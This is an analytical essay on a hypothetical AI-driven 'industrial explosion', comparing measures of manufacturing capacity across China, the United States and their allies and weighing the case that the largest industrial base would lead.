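# Manufacturing capacity and who would lead an industrial explosion

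## What an industrial explosion is and what leading one would mean

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical output. It would begin once machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) could build more machines without being limited by human labour. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. In an industrial explosion, output might double in a year or two, and later in even less time. Nothing of the kind has happened, and most economists do not expect it. If it did, a country that got well ahead could end up with most of the world's factories and weapons, and people who take the idea seriously disagree about which country that would be.

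### Why labour sets the limit today

In the textbook model of an economy where capital earns about a third of all income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. If the workforce doubles too, output roughly doubles, which economists call constant returns to scale. However, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that a society can reinvest its output in machines but not in extra workers.

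More factories would have nobody to staff them, and how we use our output reflects this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

If a machine could do a manual worker's job, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth, because a country could manufacture its workforce along with everything else. 80,000 Hours cites a calculation by Epoch AI, a research group, in which adding a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 to a standard growth model makes output grow by 30% a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years. Binder, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, calculates that output would double about every year.

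Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that this forecast is implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen, which makes it more a claim about technology than about economics. That seems right, but the fast-growth figures also depend on a claim about technology, since they all assume machines that can do nearly every physical job in the supply chain. 80,000 Hours concedes that robots might remain unable to do enough of those jobs for the process to start, or might not be allowed to.

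### Three stages

The usual outline of how an industrial explosion might go comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note. They divide the process into AI-directed human labour, fully automated robot factories, and nanotechnology.

During the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI does the planning. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system can watch the job and give advice in real time. The same recordings would let AI redesign a whole factory's workflow or coordinate thousands of people on one complicated project. This doesn't require better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough to plan and direct the work.

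Davidson and Hadshar put the gain at about tenfold, from three factors that multiply:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive, because AI brings the average worker up towards the best. Studies of output within single firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the distance between an average firm and a top one.
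- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work. Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for this factor and say only that it "could easily be" that large.

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. According to a forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, it could happen "within a few years".

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader passed on David Manheim's objection that the number may be much too low. He argues that it is based on the assumption that worker quality follows a normal distribution, whereas in real data a few people are often many times better than the rest. The reasons for thinking the number too high look stronger to me, and they follow from the reasoning in the previous paragraphs.

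Extra workers need machines to work with, and Davidson and Hadshar's three factors add almost no equipment. Running factories at night would help for a while, but energy production is harder to increase. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the American economy sector by sector and finds that even with all labour automated from the first day, energy production takes about four years to double, or 2.4 years if every plant runs around the clock. That model holds production methods fixed, so it leaves out the gains from better organisation that Davidson and Hadshar count on. Still, tenfold output in a few years would take either far more energy or far less energy per product, so it is safer to expect a smaller or slower gain.

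The gain would come from workers and factories that already exist, so today's distribution of industry matters most at this stage. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems instructing German workers in how to use German machines to build new kinds of robot. It expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if American firms have a big lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. A country would need access to the AI to benefit, and its gain need not be proportional to the size of its industry. A country whose average firm is far behind its best has more to gain from good direction. One with many office workers has more people to move into physical work, though perhaps fewer factories to put them in.

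In the stage of fully automated robot factories, machines take over physical tasks one by one until none requires people. A whole set of factories would copy itself collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. Many early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies, with more specialised designs to follow.

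After the stock of machines doubles three times, seven in every eight are new, but they may still be in the same countries as the old ones. Forethought expects each generation of robots to build the next in the same place, so an early distribution of production across countries would perpetuate itself.

Nanotechnology here means very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a bound on how short the doubling time could become. They acknowledge that fruit flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy. This stage is the most speculative, and the current location of car plants and steelworks probably has little bearing on it.

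### The hardware loop, doubling times and AI leads

The hardware loop, in which robots, machine tools and chips are used to make more and better ones, drives the later stages. For example, robots build a chip factory, and its chips run more AI systems. Those systems design better robots and operate more of them, and these robots build the next factory.

AI software has its own feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar expect that loop to start first because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical production, computer work generates far more data, and the research requires no physical labor. They also expect the software loop to run faster. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while robot technology takes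 perhaps one to four years to double.

A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but a humanoid robot would take years to manufacture by the million, even if its design were perfect. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into mass production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. They add that if fast AI progress also needs the physical loop, countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, may play a larger part in it.

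The doubling time is how long a growing stock of machines, or its output, takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it for automated industry in two ways. In one, they compare the capital in American manufacturing with what it produces. Every $5.40 of buildings and equipment adds about $2.60 of value a year, so if all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to one year.

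The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a cost of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories would also have to be built, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, but using cheap AI labour to build the robots would shorten it again. Both methods give about a year, but the same appendix ends with a figure of "a few years", so one to three years is probably a fair reading.

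The time it takes the number of robots to double would stay the same if robots never improved, but would shrink if they became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the record of related industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

An AI lead is the time by which one country's best AI models are ahead of another's. It differs from a head start, which is the time by which one country begins automated growth before another. Better models add nothing to a country's stock of machines until it has robots and factories for them to run, so a rival with more of both might start its hardware loop first, even with slightly worse models. The value of a head start depends on the doubling time. If machines double every year, a country that begins six months early has about 40% more of them than an otherwise equal rival. If they double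 every month, it has 64 times as many.

### What it would mean to lead

"Leading" could mean having the largest output, the fastest growth or the greatest usable military power, and a country can have one without the others. Suppose one country starts with 100 units of industry and doubles it every two years, while another starts with 30 and doubles every year. The smaller country grows faster from the first day but produces less for almost three and a half years. If a war or a blockade came in the second year, the smaller country would still have less industry to draw on.

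Binder measures output in physical quantities and does not convert them into GDP, because prices would change drastically once machines made everything. Ownership also complicates what counts as a country's output. In an exchange under the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the two sides agree that American companies might own robot factories in Germany and take the profits, while the German government taxed them. For military purposes, a factory's location may matter more than its ownership, since a government can seize a factory within its borders.

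Military power rests on industry, as Binder says, but a country that puts its output into housing and cars may be weaker for a time than a smaller producer that spends more on arms or has better ones. Civilian factories can switch to military production, as American car factories did when they built military aircraft in the Second World War. Automation would also weaken the link between population and military power, because a state with few people and many robots could arm itself without munitions workers and, increasingly, fight without soldiers.

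There are four views on who would come out ahead. One is that the country with the largest industrial base, currently China, has the advantage because it has the most factories to automate and the suppliers to build robots. Schmidt and Xu (2026) make a similar argument about robots in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

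A second view is that the leader in AI would lead the industrial explosion, because its AI systems would design better machines and weapons faster than anyone could copy them. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that AI far more capable than humans would bring a decisive military advantage. In the forum exchange, one of the AI 2027 scenario's authors thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

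Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, and that only a coalition that pools its members' demand and production can.

The remaining view is that leadership depends mainly on how quickly and how well a society puts AI to use, but its adherents disagree about who would lead. Campbell (2026), in *How China Caught Up on AI*, says China is betting on scale, speed and real-world adoption, and that this bet may prove decisive. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, think China's economic governance, with its weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, will prevent it from leading.

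Much of the disagreement is about how fast the hardware loop turns. If it turns slowly, a lead of some months in AI may run out before it has produced many machines, and starting size matters a great deal, but if it turns quickly, the same lead could be enough. The views also differ on whether AI can replace the know-how of experienced workers and suppliers or newcomers must still learn it on the factory floor, and on whether a country that controls advanced chips or vital minerals can stop a rival's growth by withholding them. They also differ on how fast civilian factories can switch to making weapons, and whether a larger number of weapons beats a smaller number of better ones.

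## How manufacturing capacity is measured and where countries stand

China manufactures more than any other country on every common measure, but its total ranges from about 1.6 times to more than 10 times that of the United States, depending on what statisticians count. Anyone who argues that factories would decide who leads an industrial explosion relies on at least one of these measures, and some are much more relevant to that question than others.

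### Value added and gross output

Gross output is the value of what factories sell, and manufacturing value added is that value minus the cost of the inputs they buy. If a factory buys $80 of parts and sells a phone for $100, its gross output is $100 and its value added is $20. The firm that made the parts has a gross output of $80, so their combined gross output is $180, although only one $100 phone exists. Value added avoids this double counting, and most international comparisons use it. The 2024 figures below come from Cargoson, a freight-software company, and agree with the World Bank's.

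| | Value added, 2024 | Share of world total | Change in share since 2005 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $4,661 billion | 27.7% | +18.3 |
| United States | $2,913 billion | 17.3% | −4.5 |
| European Union | $2,722 billion | 16.2% | −8.1 |
| Japan | $867 billion | 5.2% | −8.2 |
| South Korea | $416 billion | 2.5% | −0.6 |

On this measure China's industry is 1.6 times the size of America's, but the other four together are about 1.5 times the size of China's. The shares have barely moved since. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) gives the World Bank's latest shares as roughly 28% for China, 17% for the United States, 15% for the eurozone and 5% for Japan. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year* puts China's 2025 total at 34.7 trillion yuan, or about $4.85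 trillion at that year's average exchange rate.

China's lead in manufacturing looks much bigger when measured by gross output than by value added. The economist Richard Baldwin, in *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*, used OECD data for 2020, in which China had about 35% of world gross output and the United States 11%. He calls China the sole superpower because it produced more than the next nine countries combined. Its gross output was three times America's and six times Japan's, while its value added was not quite twice America's and four times Japan's. Baldwin attributes the difference to China's specialisation in industries such as electronics, where bought-in parts account for an unusually large part of the price.

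The same gap appears in newer Chinese data. China's larger manufacturers had revenue of 121 trillion yuan (about $17 trillion) in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Profit of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size in 2025*. That is about three and a half times the value added of the whole manufacturing sector, though revenue only roughly approximates gross output.

Value added is the better guide to how fast industry could grow, since only what is left after paying for inputs can become new machines. Davidson and Hadshar use it in their two-year doubling time for this reason. However, it overstates how fast a country with old equipment could grow. The World Bank's definition, which Our World in Data's *Share of manufacturing in gross domestic product (GDP)* reproduces, makes no deduction for machines wearing out, so output that only replaces them counts in full.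 Gross output is more useful for judging how much of the supply chain runs through a country. Where it is high, a robot maker could probably find its suppliers nearby, although the total also includes imported parts.

China's share of gross output rose steeply until about 2015 and then levelled off. Using OECD data up to 2022, Baldwin (2025), in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, found that China's share had fallen by almost a percentage point since 2020, while the United States' share had risen by nearly half a point. China still outproduced the next eight countries combined. Its share varied a lot by industry, from over half of the world's textiles to about a quarter of the world's vehicles, though these figures predate the surge in Chinese electric cars.

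UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, projected in 2024 that China would account for 45% of world industrial production by 2030. That looks much too high unless something breaks the recent trend, such as an industrial explosion that began in China. To raise its share of value added from 28% in 2025 to 45% in 2030, China's manufacturing would have to grow about 16% a year faster than everyone else's. It grew by 6.1% in 2025. China's share of gross output is closer to 45%, at 35%, but it has been flat for years.

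### Exchange rates and prices

Chinese factories report their sales in yuan, so comparing their output with another country's requires a currency conversion. Capital Economics, a consultancy, points out that the argument over which economy is larger is about this conversion rather than how much each country produces. The conversion can use a market exchange rate, which is the price at which people trade one currency for another, or a purchasing power parity (PPP) rate, at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries.

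Converting output to dollars at market exchange rates can make a growing industry appear to shrink. China's manufacturing value added fell from $4.91 trillion in 2021 to $4.66 trillion in 2024, according to World Bank figures in NationStat's *China Manufactura, valor añadido*. In yuan, it rose from 31.7 trillion to 33.6 trillion, according to NationStat's *China Manufatura, valor agregado*, because the yuan lost value against the dollar. Falling prices have a similar effect, since a factory that makes 6% more goods and sells them 3% cheaper reports only about 3% more revenue.

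Measuring at purchasing power parity (PPP) roughly doubles the ratio of China's manufacturing output to America's. *US can't overcome manufacturing gap with China* (Tata, 2025) puts manufacturing at $4.7 trillion in China and $2.9 trillion in the United States at market exchange rates. It then multiplies the CIA's estimates of each country's GDP at PPP by manufacturing's share of the economy, which gives $8.4 trillion and $2.6 trillion, making China's manufacturing more than three times as large as America's. (The CIA's amounts appear to be in an earlier year's prices, because its American total is below the market-rate one, but that doesn't change the ratio.)

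PPP makes sense here because a robot does the same work whatever its price. But Tata's rate covers the whole economy, including rents, haircuts and restaurant meals, which are usually much cheaper in poorer countries. Prices of traded goods tend to differ less between countries. If Chinese machinery is only a little cheaper than American machinery, his method exaggerates China's lead.

Shan (2025), in *Unraveling China's Productivity Paradox*, argues the reverse, that the price gap for manufactured goods is far wider than the economy-wide average, at which a dollar buys about twice as much in China. Some of his examples support this. Cement costs $148 a ton in the United States and $55 in China, and one cancer drug costs thirty times as much in the United States as in China. But the gaps for steel and cars are less than two to one. American steel is 75% above the world price, and a Tesla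 Model 3 is 24% to 32% cheaper in China. Steel and cars are probably closer to industrial machinery than cancer drugs are. With price gaps like those for steel and cars, China's lead in value added would be between two and three to one.

Shan, who chairs a private equity firm, makes a stronger argument that American value added includes much production done abroad. Firms such as Apple and Nvidia design products and pay others to make them. He says American statisticians class many of these firms as manufacturers, while Chinese statisticians do not. By his account, production outsourced abroad contributed $700 billion to $1 trillion of American manufacturing value added in 2023, against $200 billion to $300 billion for China. Removing both amounts would raise China's manufacturing value added at market rates from 1.6 times America's to between 2 and 2.4 times. The size of the correction is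 uncertain because he attributes the amounts only to "various estimates", and the American amounts come to 24% to 34% of the country's total, not the 30% to 40% he states. The direction seems right, and it matters here because design work alone does not give a country the capacity to build robots.

### Workers, electricity and steel

Measuring physical quantities, such as the number of workers, avoids the problem of prices. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and 18 million self-employed manufacturing workers. The United States had 12.9 million manufacturing workers that year and Japan about 10.5 million in 2024, while the European Union has around 30 million and South Korea between 4 and 5 million. These workers would be useful while AI was directing human labour. But a headcount doesn't show how well equipped they are, and industry has been growing without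 more of them. According to the United Nations' *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, manufacturing's share of world employment fell slightly between 2015 and 2025, while value added per head of population rose by 18%.

China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That is more than the combined output of the United States (roughly 4,400 a year), the European Union (2,700), Japan (1,000) and South Korea (600). Electricity generation matters for an industrial explosion because energy is one of the slowest things to expand. However, these totals include power for homes and offices, and a country can make valuable things with little electricity.

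The gap is even wider in steel. China made 961 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, down 4.4% from the year before. The United States and Japan each make around 80 million tonnes a year, South Korea a little over 60 million and the European Union about 130 million. Much of China's steel has gone into buildings, and tonnage doesn't distinguish reinforcing bars from the alloys in a jet engine.

| Measure | Year | China's figure as a multiple of America's |
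|---|---|---|
| Value added at market exchange rates | 2024 | 1.6 |
| Electricity generation | 2025 for China, 2024 for the US | about 2.4 |
| Gross output | 2020 | about 3 |
| Value added at PPP | 2024 | about 3.3 |
| Manufacturing employees | 2023 | about 8 |
| Crude steel | 2025 for China, 2024 for the US | about 12 |

Shan also disputes that the average Chinese worker produces much less than an American one, as would follow if China had eight times the workers and only about three times the output. He compared firms in shipbuilding, steel, electric vehicles, solar modules and cement, and found that Chinese workers produced on average 2.4 times as much, in physical terms, as Americans in the same industry. Tesla's Shanghai plant made a million cars in 2024 with 20,000 workers, while its California plant made 464,000 with 22,000.

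His comparison may well be right for those firms, but it can't hold for manufacturing as a whole, because eight times the workers producing 2.4 times as much each would give China nearly twenty times America's output. China's best factories are probably far ahead of its average ones. SCSP's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), from an American think tank that studies technology competition, cites Chinese state-affiliated sources reporting that in 2022 only 37% of manufacturers had reached a basic level of digitalisation and 4% had leading-edge capabilities. If so, China's ordinary factories have a lot to gain from AI direction.

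### Output, installed capacity and surge capacity

Output is what factories make in a year. Installed capacity is what their equipment could make, and surge capacity is the ability to raise production quickly above its normal rate.

Installed capacity can grow much faster than output, as it has in China's power sector. In 2025 the capacity of China's power plants grew by 16.1%, while the electricity they generated grew by 4.8%. At those rates, capacity would double in under five years and generation in about fifteen. Some four-fifths of the new capacity was wind and solar, which generate far less over a year than they would if they always ran at their rated power. Whether China appears to be growing explosively already can therefore depend on which measure is used.

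The usual measure of slack in factories is the capacity utilisation rate, which is actual production as a percentage of what the plant could produce. The rate for China's larger industrial firms was 74.4% in 2025, so running them at full capacity would raise their output by about 34%. The same increase in Chinese manufacturing would add $1.7 trillion of value a year, more than half of US manufacturing value added.

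China's spare manufacturing capacity is large because its industry is large. The Federal Reserve estimates that American factories also run at about three-quarters of capacity. Definitions differ between the two countries, so a gap of a percentage point or two means little. If both used all their spare capacity, each would raise output by about a third, and the ratio between them would hardly change.

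It is also unclear how much of the 34% China could use at short notice. The National Bureau of Statistics of China defines capacity as the output a firm could sustain for a long time if it had all the labour, materials, fuel and transport it needed. A single factory can usually get these, but if every factory increased production in the same month, many would run short of something, and actual surge capacity would be lower than the statistic implies. However, a plant can exceed its sustainable rate for a while by adding shifts and postponing maintenance.

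### Whether overcapacity is waste or a reserve

Economists usually treat persistent idle capacity as waste, because machines that sit idle for lack of customers still age, and the money spent on them could have bought something people wanted. *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how government support draws too many firms into a favoured industry, where they undercut one another until some abandon their investments. CSIS researchers estimated that China spent over 1.7% of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than four times the American level.

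Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks this apparent weakness is an advantage in AI. In her Arab News column *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage*, she accepts that China's system causes duplicated investment and thin margins, because local officials have won promotion by meeting investment and output targets and state banks have kept lending. But the resulting price wars make hardware cheap, so people buy more of it. More than 60% of the electric cars sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra cost, and each one collects data on how people drive and where the software fails. She expects drones and robots to spread and collect data in the same way.

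Zhang's argument is about cheap products already in use, not idle factories that could be repurposed. The case for a reserve also depends on a government being able to use spare plant to make something else. Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, comes closer to making that case. She says that China's capacity covers the whole chain from materials to finished goods, which would let it outproduce the United States in a long war. But she is describing all of China's capacity, not just the idle quarter.

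The usefulness of an idle factory depends on what it makes and why it is idle. A battery factory that lacks customers could restart within weeks if the state placed an order, but an obsolete one might never be worth restarting. Some of China's slack is probably in industries that supplied the property boom, since cement output fell by 6.9% in 2025 and construction shrank. Cement kilns are little help in making robots or missiles, but they would be more useful in an industrial explosion than in an ordinary war because thousands of new factories would need foundations.

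Even on generous assumptions, the advantage of spare capacity wouldn't last long. Normal growth would add 34% in about five months if output were doubling every year, and in about ten months if it were doubling every two years. Spare capacity could give a country a quick start while it retooled, and might matter a great deal in a short war, but it would be a small part of the total after two or three doublings. So the two answers are compatible. Overcapacity is expensive in peacetime but provides a modest reserve in an emergency, if the idle machines are the right kind.

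### The robot density error

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that publishes these numbers, reported a density of 166 for China in 2024, the 22nd highest in the world. South Korea had 1,220, Germany 449, Japan 446, the United States 307 and the European Union 231. Before then, people writing about Chinese automation often cited a figure of 470 for 2023, which placed China ahead of Germany and far ahead of the United States, at 295.

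China's reported robot density for 2023 fell from 470 to 167 robots per 10,000 employees because the federation changed its count of workers to the 105 million employees in the census. Before the correction, a blogger, ameliakmichael, had worked out the problem in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* by dividing the federation's count of 1.76 million Chinese robots by its published density, which gave a workforce of about 37 million. That was close to the figure in China's statistical yearbook for employees of "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies and rural ones. Our World in Data lists the same yearbook as the federation's source for Chinese labour data.

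The federation's new figure closely matches this estimate, as the blogger noted, but partly by coincidence. China had about 2 million robots by 2024, so a density of 166 per 10,000 workers implies around 120 million workers. The federation probably now counts the self-employed too.

Shan was still using the old figure in November 2025, writing that China's robot density was 50% higher than America's, when it is a little over half as high. The lower figure suggests that China still has much left to automate, but it doesn't mean China is behind. China has 2 million robots, about four and a half times Japan's total, while America's density implies that it has only about 400,000. China also installs more robots each year than the rest of the world combined. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade association A3, told The Robot Report that at this pace China would probably climb the density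 rankings quickly.

A country's total number of robots is a better guide than robot density to what it can build now, but density indicates how much human work remains to automate. China would need nearly 15 million robots to match South Korea's density, more than seven times as many as it has.

### Measures that fit an industrial explosion

Manufacturing value added includes clothes and televisions as well as machine tools, but most factory output cannot be used to make other goods. The hardware loop needs machines that cut and shape metal, motors and batteries that move robots, and equipment to generate and distribute power. The most informative measure would be a country's yearly output of each of these as a share of its existing stock, since that ratio limits how fast the stock can grow.

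Chinese factories made 371 gigawatts of generating equipment in 2025, 37.6% more than the year before. That was nearly a tenth of the 3,891 gigawatts of capacity installed in the country's power plants, before subtracting exports and replacements. China also made 833 gigawatts of solar cells. If it had installed them all at home and they had run for as many hours as its existing panels, they would have added roughly 8% to its electricity supply. At that rate of production, solar alone would take about twelve years to double the supply. The solar industry would have to grow several times over to keep up with factories that doubled every year or two.

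The evidence on batteries and motors is less complete. Shan says that China makes as much as two-thirds of the world's lithium batteries and electric vehicles. SCSP says that Chinese firms dominate the supply of batteries and electric motors for robots, but gives no share for motors. China's output of 16.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in 2025 is indirect evidence of this dominance, since each vehicle needs a battery and at least one motor. However, car motors are much larger than the motors in a robot's joints, so the vehicle figure is better evidence of China's capacity to supply magnets and copper wire than of its capacity to make robot parts.

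Machine tools are the biggest gap in the data. The table of industrial output in China's annual communiqué lists 29 products and subgroups, from yarn to 3D printers, but not machine tools, batteries or electric motors. International figures for machine tools come mostly from trade associations and measure sales in money, so a hundred basic lathes can count the same as one machine that cuts to within a thousandth of a millimetre. A country with many basic lathes and no precision machines could expand quickly in simple products and still depend on imports for the parts that robots and chip factories need. Counts of machines by precision, with the share of each class that domestic firms can build, would be a better guide to who could start a hardware loop than any of the national totals.

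## The case that the largest industrial base would win

The simplest answer to who would lead an industrial explosion is whichever country has the most industry when it starts. The case for this answer is that AI spreads between countries much faster than factories do:

1. AI models spread to other countries, or rivals copy them, within months.
2. Factories, suppliers and skilled workers take years to build up.
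3. The early robots will come from whoever already makes motors, batteries and electronics at scale.
4. So the country with the most industry gets the most physical power out of any given level of AI.

The writers closest to this view each defend part of the argument for it, and most are thinking about the next few years rather than an industrial explosion.

### How quickly rivals catch up in AI

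Wang's annual essay on China and technology, *2025 letter* (2025), says China is behind the United States in AI "but not by years". Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leading American models. Many of the world's AI researchers earned their degrees at Chinese universities, and some may return to China. Wang concludes that if American labs built superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably follow soon after, and the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

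The comparison with the bomb is less reassuring for China than Wang suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If an economy could double every year, a country with a four-year head start would grow sixteenfold before its rival began, so a temporary monopoly could be enough to decide who leads.

The better evidence is how little computing power Chinese labs have needed. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that less than 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity goes to China. Most leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts at most, while he expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet publicly available Chinese models are not far behind. This may be partly because American labs spend about half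 their computing power on experiments, and even the largest training runs use under 200 megawatts at a time. A follower that learns which experiments worked doesn't have to repeat the ones that failed.

However, this evidence covers only published models. Patel notes that American labs have been holding back some of their best ones, and a rival can't easily imitate a model it can't use. The rival would have to steal the model or rediscover the methods behind it.

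China would also need chips to run a copied model, but its shortage of them probably wouldn't stop it from using AI to direct human labour. Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2028, and he treats 50 gigawatts of Chinese chips as worth about 20 of American ones. The podcast's host guesses that one gigawatt could support about a million AI office workers. On those numbers, even if all 30 gigawatts were Chinese chips, they could support 12 million AI workers, or one for every nine of China's 105 million manufacturing employees, which is roughly the ratio of foremen to workers in many factories. This estimate is very rough, and the rest of the economy would also need these chips. Running hundreds of millions of robots on so few chips would be much harder.

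### How slowly industry grows

Industry takes a long time to build compared with any plausible AI lead. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* (early 2025) says that an American producer of rare-earth magnets went from construction to early production in a few years, but that high-volume capacity takes five to ten. It also describes Leaderdrive, a Chinese company that started in 2003 to make a very precise type of gearbox pioneered by a Japanese firm. Within 14 years, Leaderdrive had made over 100,000 and taken 90% of the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis uses this example to show how fast a country with a strong industrial base can catch up, but it also shows how long a newcomer needs even with that base around it.

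Nearby industry also speeds up product development. In 2016 the American camera company GoPro launched a drone to compete with DJI, the Chinese market leader. According to SemiAnalysis, each new version took GoPro several weeks, probably because the designs came from California and the factories were in Asia. DJI, in Shenzhen, could get almost any part within hours. GoPro's drone cost slightly more than DJI's and had a shorter battery life, and some units lost power in flight. GoPro recalled it and later left the market.

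Wang's favourite example is the phone maker Xiaomi, which announced in 2021 that it would make electric cars and was shipping them four years later. Apple spent ten years and $10 billion on the same idea and gave up. Wang attributes the difference to what *The Real China Model* (Wang and Kroeber, 2025) calls deep infrastructure, including ports, railways, data networks, electricity and the know-how of people who have built similar things before. Comparing two companies can't establish this, and Apple may have decided that cars were a bad business. But Wang also says that Chinese carmakers take about 18 months to get a new design on the road, while American, German and Japanese carmakers take five years. That gap is harder to explain by one company's choices.

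All these delays occurred when people did the designing and building. An AI system that could simulate a drone accurately would need fewer prototypes, and one that could teach an inexperienced workforce might shorten the years of practice, but both would still need the parts.

### Who would make the first robots

China has a head start in robots because it makes so many electric cars. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Xu say that the cost of robot hardware has more than halved as Chinese carmakers drove down the price of batteries, sensors and actuators, the devices that move a robot's joints. They put China's share of the market for lidar, which measures distance with lasers, at about 70%. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) says robot makers also get power electronics and quality control from the car industry. It expects the lasting advantages in humanoid robots to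 lie in supply chains and factory tooling.

SemiAnalysis found that a common type of robot arm would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Even at that price, many of the "American" parts would contain Chinese components and materials. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a humanoid robot for $16,000 that uses no American components.

This cost gap affects how fast a country's industry grows as well as how large it is at the start. At 2.2 times the price, the robot in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation would pay for itself in eleven months instead of five. The gap should narrow as robots replace the expensive American labour used to build them, but the early doublings of American industry would be slower.

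China's supply chain has gaps, though. Japan's Nabtesco makes nearly 60% of the gearboxes for medium and large industrial robots, German firms make most of the grippers, and several countries make servo motors, which control a robot's movements precisely. Cheung (2025) testified to a US congressional commission that Chinese robot makers depend on foreign suppliers for high-end actuators and AI processors. Schmidt and Xu concede the same about advanced servo motors. Most of these parts come from American allies rather than from the United States, so the gaps are stronger evidence that an alliance could win than that America could win alone.

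### Weaker AI in more machines

If AI is only a little better in one country than in another, the number of machines that use it may matter more than its quality. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a Chinese strategy based on this idea in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten). He divides the competition into computing power, models and applications. He thinks America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years in models. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, particularly those involving hardware.

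On Alexander's account, China plans to spend about ten years catching up in chips. Until then it would use smuggled chips and copied research to stay within a year or two of the American models, while putting its own models to work in as many machines as possible. If America's better AI was still answering questions in a data centre while China's was running tens of thousands of humanoid robots, drones and missile-targeting systems, China would win. Alexander calls this "a very practical strategy", but says his account comes mostly from personal conversations. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two countries' bets similarly. It puts the United States ahead overall, but with China gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

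Whether weaker AI is good enough depends on the job. A drone that can already find its target gains little from a smarter model, but a system designing a cheaper motor or a better chip factory might gain a lot. Relying on weaker AI therefore looks like a better strategy for operating machines than for designing them.

Supporters of this view also think that data from machines in use would improve China's AI. Schmidt and Xu argue that whichever country deploys robots faster will collect more data, which will improve the robots and lead to more deployment. They say China accounted for over 80% of the humanoid robots installed in 2025. Zhang argues in Arab News that overcapacity makes hardware cheap, which would lead to the same loop. She points out that DJI recently cut its prices in China by more than 20%, and that its drones now spray about a third of the country's farmland.

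This is probably the weakest part of the case, because having many machines doesn't guarantee useful data. Cheung says that most of China's industrial robots do basic work with little AI. A welding arm that repeats the same movement a million times records almost nothing that would help a robot handle an unfamiliar object. Schmidt and Xu themselves report that Chinese cities are opening special sites where robots practise in mock shops and care homes, which suggests that ordinary use isn't supplying enough data. Guo and Xu go further, claiming that America has the better industrial and physical-world data because censorship and bureaucratic barriers make Chinese data worse and harder to share. That is hard to believe of factory data, given how many of the factories are in China, though a company in one province may well be unable to use data from another.

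### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on AI spreading quickly. China's lead in cheap robot parts is well documented, and a rival would struggle to build a comparable supply chain in months. But without good enough AI, a large industrial base would keep growing at ordinary speed while a rival's factories multiplied.

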